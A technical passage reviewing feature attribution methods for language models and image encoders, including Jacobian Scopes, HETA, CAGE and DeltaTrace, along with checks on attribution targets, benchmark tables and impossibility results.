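On LLaMA-3.2 1B, u₁ accounts for only about 37% of the sum of the eigenvalues, and the first ten directions for about 65%. Even so, using 256 directions improved the benchmark result only slightly.

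*Temperature Scope* explains how confident the model is, using the length of h as the target. Since h is its length times its direction, h = ‖h‖ĥ, the logits are ‖h‖ × Wĥ. If the direction stays the same, a longer h spreads the logits further apart and makes the distribution more peaked. Token i's score is the norm of the target's gradient, ‖ĥᵀJᵢ‖.

The Temperature Scope score ranks tokens in the same order as the length of the inner-product target's plain gradient. With h as the representation, that gradient is Jᵢᵀh = ‖h‖ × Jᵢᵀĥ for token i, so its length is ‖h‖ times the Temperature Scope score, and ‖h‖ is the same for every token.

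In the three-feature example, we can treat each feature as a token with a one-number embedding and the outputs (3, 2) as both the hidden state and the logits of two words. Then (1, −1)/√2 is the only direction in which F has a non-zero eigenvalue.

| Target | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of the first word (Semantic Scope) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Fisher Scope | 2.12 | 0.71 | 0 |
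| Temperature Scope | 1.11 | 0.55 | 1.39 |
| Plain gradient of the inner-product target | 4 | 2 | 5 |

The last two rows differ only by the factor ‖h‖ = 3.61. They also show a problem with reading Temperature Scope as a measure of uncertainty. Liu and colleagues show that, if the direction of h stays fixed, Temperature Scope ranks tokens by their effect on the distribution's entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. Here feature 3 ranks first, but raising it adds the same amount to both logits, which changes neither the probabilities nor the entropy. Raising it both lengthens h and turns it, and the two effects on entropy cancel.

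A second weakness is that Temperature Scope's scores depend on certain learned weights in the tested models being unequal. To compute h, these models divide the hidden state by its root mean square and then multiply each coordinate by one of these weights. If the weights were all equal, h would have the same length for every input, and Temperature Scope would give every token a score of zero.

Liu and colleagues recommend Temperature Scope mainly for number sequences, where the probabilities often form a bell curve over neighbouring values. The length of h then controls the curve's width. When LLaMA-3.2 continued a chaotic sequence, the highest scores fell on earlier stretches that resembled the most recent one. An explanation of a single value, such as "84", would have left out the other plausible values. They recommend Fisher Scope for translation. In a line from Dante, it linked the prediction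 "world" to the single Italian word "mondo", but for a phrase with no word-for-word equivalent it spread the scores over several Italian words.

### The Jacobian Scopes benchmark

Liu and colleagues tested the methods on six models from the LLaMA-3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3 families, with 1 to 4 billion parameters. They used 1,000 passages from each of two datasets. LAMBADA contains stories whose last word is hard to guess without the whole passage, and IWSLT2017 contains German sentences from TED talks with English translations. On both datasets, the models had to predict the last word.

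For each method, they replaced the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zero vectors and recorded the change in the log-probability of the correct word. The table shows the combined results for three models. A more negative number means the method found tokens that mattered more.

| Method | LLaMA-3.2 1B, LAMBADA | LLaMA-3.2 1B, IWSLT | Qwen2.5 3B, LAMBADA | Qwen2.5 3B, IWSLT | Gemma-3 4B, LAMBADA | Gemma-3 4B, IWSLT |
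|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.26 | −0.30 | −0.29 | −0.20 | −0.29 | −0.18 |
| Integrated Gradients | −1.19 | −1.04 | −1.39 | −1.12 | −1.50 | −1.34 |
| Gradient times input | −1.28 | −1.04 | −1.39 | −1.11 | −1.70 | −1.17 |
| Semantic Scope | −1.30 | −1.06 | −1.34 | −1.01 | −1.78 | −1.06 |
| Temperature Scope | −1.32 | −1.09 | −1.55 | −1.20 | −1.78 | −0.99 |
| Fisher Scope | −1.32 | −1.08 | −1.41 | −1.15 | −1.81 | −1.20 |

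Liu and colleagues report that the best Scope significantly beat the best established method in ten of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. One comparison was inconclusive, and Integrated Gradients won on Gemma-3 4B with IWSLT. These comparisons slightly favour the Scopes, because the best of the three was picked after the results were known. But Fisher Scope on its own has a better average than both established methods in 11 combinations, and Temperature Scope does in nine.

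Most of the differences between methods are small compared with the gap between any method and random removal. Temperature Scope's one loss also depends on how the test removes tokens. When the test replaced them with a padding token instead of the zero vector, Temperature Scope had the best average on Gemma-3 4B with IWSLT.

Liu and colleagues are surprised that targets ignoring the correct word do so well in a test of that word's log-probability. They suggest that the tokens that change the whole distribution are also the ones its likely predictions depend on.

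A simpler explanation may be that all the methods that target the correct word explain its logit, while the test measures its log-probability, which also depends on competing words. With only two possible words, Fisher Scope ranks tokens exactly as the gradient of the log-probability does. The benchmark would need to include that gradient to show whether explaining the whole distribution has any advantage of its own.

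*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) uses both the target token's log-probability and the whole next-token distribution. For each earlier token, HETA adds two numbers. The first measures the curvature of the target token's log-probability, which can be large even where the slope is zero. The second is the KL divergence between the next-token distributions with and without the earlier token. HETA then multiplies the sum by a measure of how much attention flows from the earlier token to the target position.

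HETA gives equal weight to three parts that measure different things, so its result doesn't explain a single target function. All three parts are non-negative, so the result also can't show when an input counts against the target.

HETA explains one token at a time, and its main test uses the first token of each answer. Pramanik and colleagues built 2,000 passages that join part of a story to a science text containing the answer to a question. They scored each method by its attribution to important tokens in the science text minus its attribution to those in the story. HETA scored 4.25 to 5.10 on four models, and the next best method scored 3.35 to 3.78.

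These numbers don't fit the stated definition, which rescales the attributions to sum to 1, so a method with only non-negative scores can't exceed 1. HETA may still be better than the alternatives, but the size of its lead is hard to interpret.

### Tracing influence through a long response

When a model reasons before it answers, the prompt may affect the answer mainly through the reasoning. For example, a word problem might describe someone who has 3 apples, buys 4 and eats 2. If the model writes "3 + 4 = 7, 7 − 2 = 5", it can copy the answer, 5, from its calculation. Attributing only the answer, with the calculation held fixed, therefore gives the prompt little credit.

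Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, address this with a method called CAGE. It first attributes each generated token to all earlier tokens, including generated ones. It then sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest so that the scores for each generated token sum to 1. Finally, for each prompt token, it multiplies the scores along every path to the answer and adds up the products.

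Suppose a calculation gets 0.8 of its attribution from prompt token A and 0.2 from prompt token B. The answer gets 0.8 from the calculation and 0.1 directly from each prompt token. A method that counts only direct influence would score A and B equally, at 0.1. CAGE also adds their influence through the calculation, so A gets 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.74 and B gets 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.26.

Walker and Ewetz argue that adding up the maps of separate output tokens discards this indirect influence. The objection is strongest when the target is only the final answer. If the target is the log-probability of the whole response, the sum includes the calculation's tokens, and removing a number from the prompt lowers their probability. But that sum measures how likely the model was to write the calculation, not how much the answer relied on it.

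They tested CAGE with five attribution methods on four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models. On maths problems with irrelevant sentences mixed in, they measured what proportion of the relevant sentences received a roughly equal share of the attribution. CAGE improved the result in 17 of 20 cases, by 40% on average. In one of the larger gains, the proportion rose from 0.19 to 0.44. This measure is higher when attribution is spread evenly, but the model may not have used the sentences equally. Deletion tests are better evidence, and in the main tables CAGE did better than the direct maps in all 80 comparisons. The average improvement was 16% on the maths problems and 11% on the two other datasets.

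CAGE has no target function in the usual sense, because its scores don't add up to a change in any output. One step rescales the scores to sum to 1, even when the prompt barely affected the answer. Another can give a score of zero to a token that counted against the answer. Walker and Ewetz defend both steps, reporting that performance falls substantially without them.

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the signs of the token scores and starts from an explicit target, the summed log-probability of a fixed response. It runs the model on the original prompt and on a copy in which an end-of-text marker replaces the tokens being explained, then divides the difference between the two sums among those tokens. A token's score is positive if it supported the response and negative if it opposed it. Because the scores add up to the measured difference, a user can also total them for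 a sentence or passage.

DeltaTrace divides the difference by working backwards through the network, as an ordinary gradient computation does, but it uses the average slope between the two runs instead of the slope at one input. For example, the function from the first section rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, so its gradient at x = 2 is zero. Its average slope from x = 0 to x = 2 is ½, and multiplying that by the change of 2 gives x the full credit of 1. Where the network multiplies two quantities that both change, DeltaTrace splits their joint effect equally. The procedure needs two forward runs and one backward pass.

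In a deletion test on the model Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace scored best of seven methods on ten of 13 retrieval and reasoning tasks. A competing method, FlashTrace, scored best on the other three, which ask for several separate items at once. One of DeltaTrace's largest improvements was on a set of maths problems, where it scored 0.232 and FlashTrace scored 0.349 (lower is better). The test measures how well the model still predicts the full stored response, which is close to DeltaTrace's own target and gives it an advantage over methods that explain something else.

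In another test, Liang and colleagues hid facts in long texts and checked whether the highest-scoring 10% of tokens contained them. DeltaTrace recovered 5.67 to 24.33 percentage points more of this evidence than FlashTrace. This test gives more independent support because it doesn't use the model's probabilities to judge the ranking. However, a paraphrase still counts as a loss under DeltaTrace's target, as it does under any target based on the log-probability of fixed wording.

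## Checking the chosen target and reporting it

Attribution software returns an orderly map for almost any target, so users have to look for problems deliberately. They can change the target, rotate or retrain the encoder, and compare several reasonable targets. Changing the target should come first, because a method whose maps don't depend on the target can pass the other checks.

### Changing the target

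Maps for two substantively different targets should usually differ. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf tested this in *When Explanations Lie* (2019) by computing one map for the logit of an image's true class and another for the logit of a random class. They compared the maps using SSIM, a measure of visual similarity that equals 1 for identical images.

On 200 ImageNet photographs, the SSIM was very close to 1 for most modified backpropagation methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the rest of the methods tested. Modified backpropagation methods, such as LRP, pass a relevance score back through the network using altered versions of the gradient rules. Guided Backpropagation, Deep Taylor Decomposition, Excitation Backprop and common versions of LRP all failed. One version of LRP gave almost the same map for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel".

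Many of these methods fail because they pass back only positive contributions, so each layer multiplies the relevance scores by a matrix with no negative entries. Suppose every layer uses the matrix with rows (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), and the scores start at (1, 0) for one class and (0, 1) for another. After one layer they are (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). After three layers they are (0.504, 0.496) and (0.496, 0.504), and after ten they differ only in the seventh decimal place.

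In general, the product of many such matrices approaches a rank-1 matrix, which has the form cγᵀ for two fixed vectors c and γ. Multiplying it by any starting vector v gives c × (γᵀv), so the class changes only the size of the result. Rescaling the map for display then removes that difference. Ordinary gradients involve negative entries, which can prevent this convergence. A rotation matrix, for example, has negative entries and preserves the angle between two vectors through any number of layers.

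Sixt and colleagues proved this convergence for the positive-only rule and measured it for the other methods by sending random vectors back through the network. DeepLIFT was the only modified backpropagation method to pass their tests. It tracks positive and negative contributions separately but lets them influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed that interaction, DeepLIFT converged too.

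*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) instead interprets such maps as representations of the input information used in a decision, not as scores for the inputs. Even if this is right, a map that hardly changes with the class can't explain why the network chose one class over another.

Some variants of these methods subtract the map of the competing classes, but Sixt and colleagues argue that this doesn't solve the problem. If two maps are nearly identical, their difference is tiny, and rescaling makes it look like strong evidence. They also suggest that the failure went unnoticed partly because standard datasets show one object per image, so images with two objects are better for this check.

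With an encoder, the user can change the direction that defines the target. In the three-feature example, the inner-product target uses the direction (3, 2) and gives the scores (4, 4, 5). The perpendicular direction (−2, 3) gives (−7, 6, 1). If the maps for perpendicular directions look the same on a real encoder, the method's output probably doesn't depend on the target.

Using another image's representation as the direction is a weaker test. Encoders that end in a ReLU produce representations with no negative coordinates, so the representations of unrelated images can point in similar directions. The maps for these directions would then be similar even with a sound method. Subtracting the average representation from the direction reduces this problem.

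### Rotating the representation

To run this check, the user multiplies the encoder's output by a random rotation matrix, encodes any reference examples again, and recomputes the map with the same baseline and masks. For targets built from inner products, distances or cosine similarities, including COCOA's, the two maps should match up to rounding error.

If the scores don't match, the target may depend on the axes, as a single coordinate does, or the user may not have rotated a stored vector along with the encoder's output. In the three-feature example, the direction (−3, 4) from corpus and foil gives the scores (−10, 8, 1). The 53-degree rotation turns this direction into (1.4, 4.8), which gives the same scores. If the user rotates the encoder's output but keeps the old direction, the scores become (−10, 0, −5), and feature 2 loses all its credit. The same mistake can happen in ordinary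 use when someone updates an encoder but keeps the reference vectors from the previous version.

The attribution method can also change the map. Modified backpropagation rules treat positive and negative weights differently, so adding a rotation as a final layer can alter the maps they produce even though the target function is the same.

With a linear probe, the user has to rotate the probe's weights too, or retrain it. Retraining gives an equivalent probe if the training penalty depends on the sum of the squared weights, because rotation preserves that sum. A penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values depends on the axes, so retraining can produce a different probe.

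### Retraining the encoder

An attribution can be correct for one trained model but not for another trained on the same data. Suppose features 1 and 3 of the three-feature model are always equal in the training data. The weights (2, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 3) then give the same output for every training example, but the scores for x = (1, 2, 1) are (2, 0, 1) with the first weights and (0, 0, 3) with the second. Both fit the training data equally well, so training could produce either unless something else, such as weight decay, separates them.

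Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that when features are interchangeable in this way, no ranking can at once reflect each model, stay the same after retraining and order every feature. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable rankings. They propose averaging SHAP importance over at least 25 trained models and reporting ties between features that the average can't separate. The average describes what a group of models relies on, so it can't replace an explanation of the one model in use.

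The survey covers the overall importance of features, not attribution maps of single inputs to an encoder. Still, neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, so the ranking of individual pixels is likely to be unstable too. Comparing the total scores of image patches is more informative.

For an encoder, the user trains a second copy from a different random seed, encodes the references again and compares the maps. Coordinate 5 of one copy need not correspond to coordinate 5 of the other, so the comparison works only for targets that don't depend on matching coordinates.

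This comparison also provides the baseline that Crabbé and van der Schaar didn't report for their encoders trained on different tasks. If the copies' maps match poorly, users should limit their conclusions to the encoder they explained, although the mismatch doesn't make either map wrong.

### Trying other defensible targets

Users often have several reasonable targets to choose from, such as two foils or two ways of wording a caption. They should compute a map for each and report how well the rankings agree. In the earlier example with a fixed corpus, using no foil gave the scores (−4, 8, 4), one foil gave (−10, 8, 1) and another gave (4, 0, 2). The first two rank the features identically (correlation 1), and the third reverses that ranking (correlation −1). A claim that feature 2 matters most would depend on the foil.

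For images, it helps to report the overlap of the top 5% or 10% of pixels as well as the rank correlation, because the meaningless order of thousands of unimportant pixels can dominate the correlation.

Some disagreement comes from the attribution method. RISE, for example, uses random masks, so two runs with the same target give slightly different maps. Running the method twice for each target shows how much agreement is possible. If two runs with one foil have a rank correlation of 0.7, then 0.65 between foils is no cause for concern, but 0.2 is.

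Sarpong and Commey propose a similar procedure for disagreements between attribution methods. The user first confirms that both methods explain the same output and use the same features. The user then compares the baselines and the ways of hiding features, and finally measures each method's approximation error against a slower, more accurate run. Only disagreement that remains after these checks counts as substantive. A user comparing targets can follow the same steps, changing only the target.

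If defensible targets give different attributions, the user can choose the target that best fits the question and explain why, or report only the features that rank highly for all of them. Choosing the map that looks most sensible would defeat the purpose of the check.

### Why deletion and insertion tests can't choose a target

Deletion and insertion tests track a number as features disappear or return, so the user must again choose which output to measure. The table uses the inner-product target and the corpus-minus-foil target from the three-feature example. For each map, it shows how far both targets fall after the user sets that map's highest-scoring feature to zero.

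| Map | Feature removed | Fall in similarity to the original | Fall in corpus minus foil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the original, (4, 4, 5) | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Corpus minus foil, (−10, 8, 1) | 2 | 4 | 8 |

Each map scores best when the deletion test measures the target that map explains. This always happens in a linear model, because each feature's score is exactly the amount by which the target falls when that feature is deleted. Deletion tests can therefore compare attribution methods that explain the same target, but they can't show which target is right.

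Lin and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested COCOA. They first tracked the similarity to the corpus minus the similarity to the foil, and COCOA did best with every encoder and attribution method. They call this result "perhaps unsurprising" because COCOA explains that same quantity, but they consider it an important sanity check.

Their second test, described in the section on reference examples, tracked a classifier's probability instead. This measure is more independent, but training the classifier requires labels, and the corpus was used because labels were missing. A user who has such a classifier could explain its logit directly.

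The classifier isn't fully independent either. Its weights for a class often point in roughly the same direction as that class's average representation minus the average of the others. COCOA explains almost the same direction when the foil is a random sample. If the two directions coincide, the second test is much like the first.

Planted features give less circular evidence. Sarpong and Commey describe a protocol for text models in which researchers add a known shortcut to the training data, confirm that the model uses it, and check whether the attribution ranks it near the top. For an image encoder, a researcher could stamp a small symbol on every training image of one class, train the encoder with the labels, and confirm that the symbol moves the representation towards that class. They could then check which targets produce attributions that highlight the symbol. This tests the target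 and the attribution method together, but success with an obvious symbol doesn't guarantee success with a subtle feature.

### A test on supervised contrastive encoders

Supervised contrastive learning uses labels to give images of the same class similar representations and images of different classes dissimilar ones. *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this produces better attributions than training a classifier with cross-entropy, the standard classification loss. It also tests triplet loss, which compares each image with one from its own class and one from another.

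The contrastive encoders had no class outputs, so Arrighi and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each frozen encoder. They used the logit of the classifier's predicted class as the Grad-CAM target. The resulting maps therefore explain the classifier's decision, not the representation as a whole.

The experiments used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on a 50-class subset of ImageNet, with five training runs for each loss. The table gives the Grad-CAM results for the ImageNet subset.

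| Property | Measure | Better | Cross-entropy | Supervised contrastive | Triplet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Average prediction as the highest-scoring pixels disappear | Lower | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Continuity | SSIM between maps before and after adding slight noise to the image | Higher | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Contrastivity | SSIM between maps for the predicted class and a random other class | Lower | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
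| Complexity | Entropy of the map, which is lower when the map is more concentrated | Lower | 10.20 | 9.70 | 10.07 |
| Coherence | Share of maps whose top pixel is on the labelled object | Higher | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Coherence | Share of the attribution on the labelled object | Higher | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.55 |

Supervised contrastive training did best on faithfulness, continuity and complexity, including on CIFAR-10, where it tied with triplet loss on continuity. It did worst on contrastivity, which is essentially the random-logit test. Grad-CAM still passes that test easily, since an SSIM of 0.34 is far from 1, but the maps from this encoder depend less on the target.

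The faithfulness result is hard to interpret. Arrighi and colleagues acknowledge that cross-entropy maps may not be less faithful, because contrastive encoders may cope better with missing pixels. The measure also depends on how high the prediction starts and how quickly it falls when any pixels are removed. Removing pixels in random order for each encoder would help separate the quality of the map from the encoder's response to missing pixels. The encoders also differed in accuracy, with 89.2% for cross-entropy, 85.9% for supervised contrastive training and 82.6% for triplet loss.

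They call the coherence results inconclusive because the standard deviations are large, for example 0.37 around the average of 0.84. But a top pixel is either on the object or off it, and a yes-or-no result with an average of 0.84 always has a standard deviation of about 0.37. The standard deviation measures the spread across images, not the uncertainty of the average. With 500 images, the averages would be uncertain by only about 0.02, so triplet loss probably does worse on this measure. The difference between 0.84 and 0.85 would still be too small to interpret.

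### What a well-chosen target can't fix

Users often want to know what would happen if a feature changed slightly. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that users can't reliably infer this from a large group of methods, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP, without further assumptions about the model.

Two models each take one feature, x, with an input of 1 and a baseline of 0. Model A returns x. Model B rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1.1 at x = 0.9, then falls with a slope of −1, so it returns 1 at x = 1. Both outputs are 1 higher at the input than at the baseline, so a complete method gives the feature a score of 1 in both cases. But increasing x slightly from 1 raises the output of model A and lowers the output of model B.

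The theorem covers methods that are complete and, in Bilodeau and colleagues' sense, linear. Here "linear" means that if a model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. Linearity in the target is a different property, which concerns sums of outputs.

Suppose a user wants to distinguish two kinds of local behaviour, such as rising and falling, from the attribution alone. Let specificity be the probability of recognising the first kind correctly in the worst case, and sensitivity the same for the second. The theorem states that

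specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Guessing achieves the same limit. A coin flip gives 0.5 for both, and always answering "rising" gives 1 and 0.

The proof needs two assumptions:

- **The input and baseline.** The feature can vary continuously around the input, and the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about.
- **The models.** The set of possible models is flexible enough to combine any local behaviour of interest with suitable piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere.

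Large enough ReLU networks can represent piecewise linear functions, so they meet the second assumption for behaviours such as rising and falling. The proof keeps the model fixed near the input and changes it elsewhere to give the attribution any desired value. Choosing a different target doesn't avoid the problem if the possible target functions are equally flexible.

Real training doesn't produce every possible model, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets. They trained ten networks per dataset and tested whether attribution methods could tell if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to chance on images.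 But the image tests changed one pixel at a time, so they give little information about whether a map identifies an important region.

The theorem concerns what a user can infer about a model's local behaviour from the scores of a method that satisfies completeness and linearity. Some later works misstate it. Caraker and colleagues write that it shows the two properties can't coexist, but SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both. Sarpong and Commey describe it as proof that no method can combine the two with a form of faithfulness, and that disagreement between methods is therefore unavoidable.

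A score can still be valid for its intended purpose. In the one-feature example, a score of 1 correctly describes the change from the baseline to the input in both models, but reading it as a prediction about the next small change is a mistake. Sarpong and Commey also warn against claiming that raising a feature by one unit would change the output by the feature's score.

For questions about small changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend making the changes and running the model. If the output can't change faster than a known rate L, their test detects an effect of size ε within a distance δ with probability

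1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

after n random trials. For L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five trials detect the effect of a single feature 92% of the time. The cost grows quickly with the number of features, and they estimate about 20,000 trials for a group of ten. For an encoder, the user would track the chosen target in these trials, so the target still has to fit the question.

### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for attribution studies, which they don't present as an agreed standard. It covers the output being explained, the features, the baseline, the method's settings, the evidence that the result is reliable, and whether the displayed scores are signed, clipped or rescaled. In their image classifier example, they report the output in one line, as the logit of the predicted class.

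An encoder's target takes longer to describe because it includes reference examples and stored vectors. The Attribution Contract covers similar details for generated text. The table gives an invented example of what a report could state for an image encoder explained with COCOA.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and layer | ResNet-50 trained with SimCLR, using the layer before the projection head |
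| Target function | Average similarity to the corpus minus average similarity to the foil |
| Class or reference set | Corpus of 100 training photographs of springer spaniels and a foil of 1,500 random training photographs, with file lists |
| Score | Cosine similarity, without a softmax or other rescaling |
| Baseline | The input photograph with a Gaussian blur of 30 pixels |
| What was held fixed | The encoder's weights and the average corpus and foil representations |
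| Method and display | Integrated Gradients with 200 steps, showing signed scores averaged over the colour channels |
| Checks | Maps for a perpendicular direction, a rotated representation, a retrained encoder and two other foils, with rank correlations and the overlap of the top 10% of pixels |
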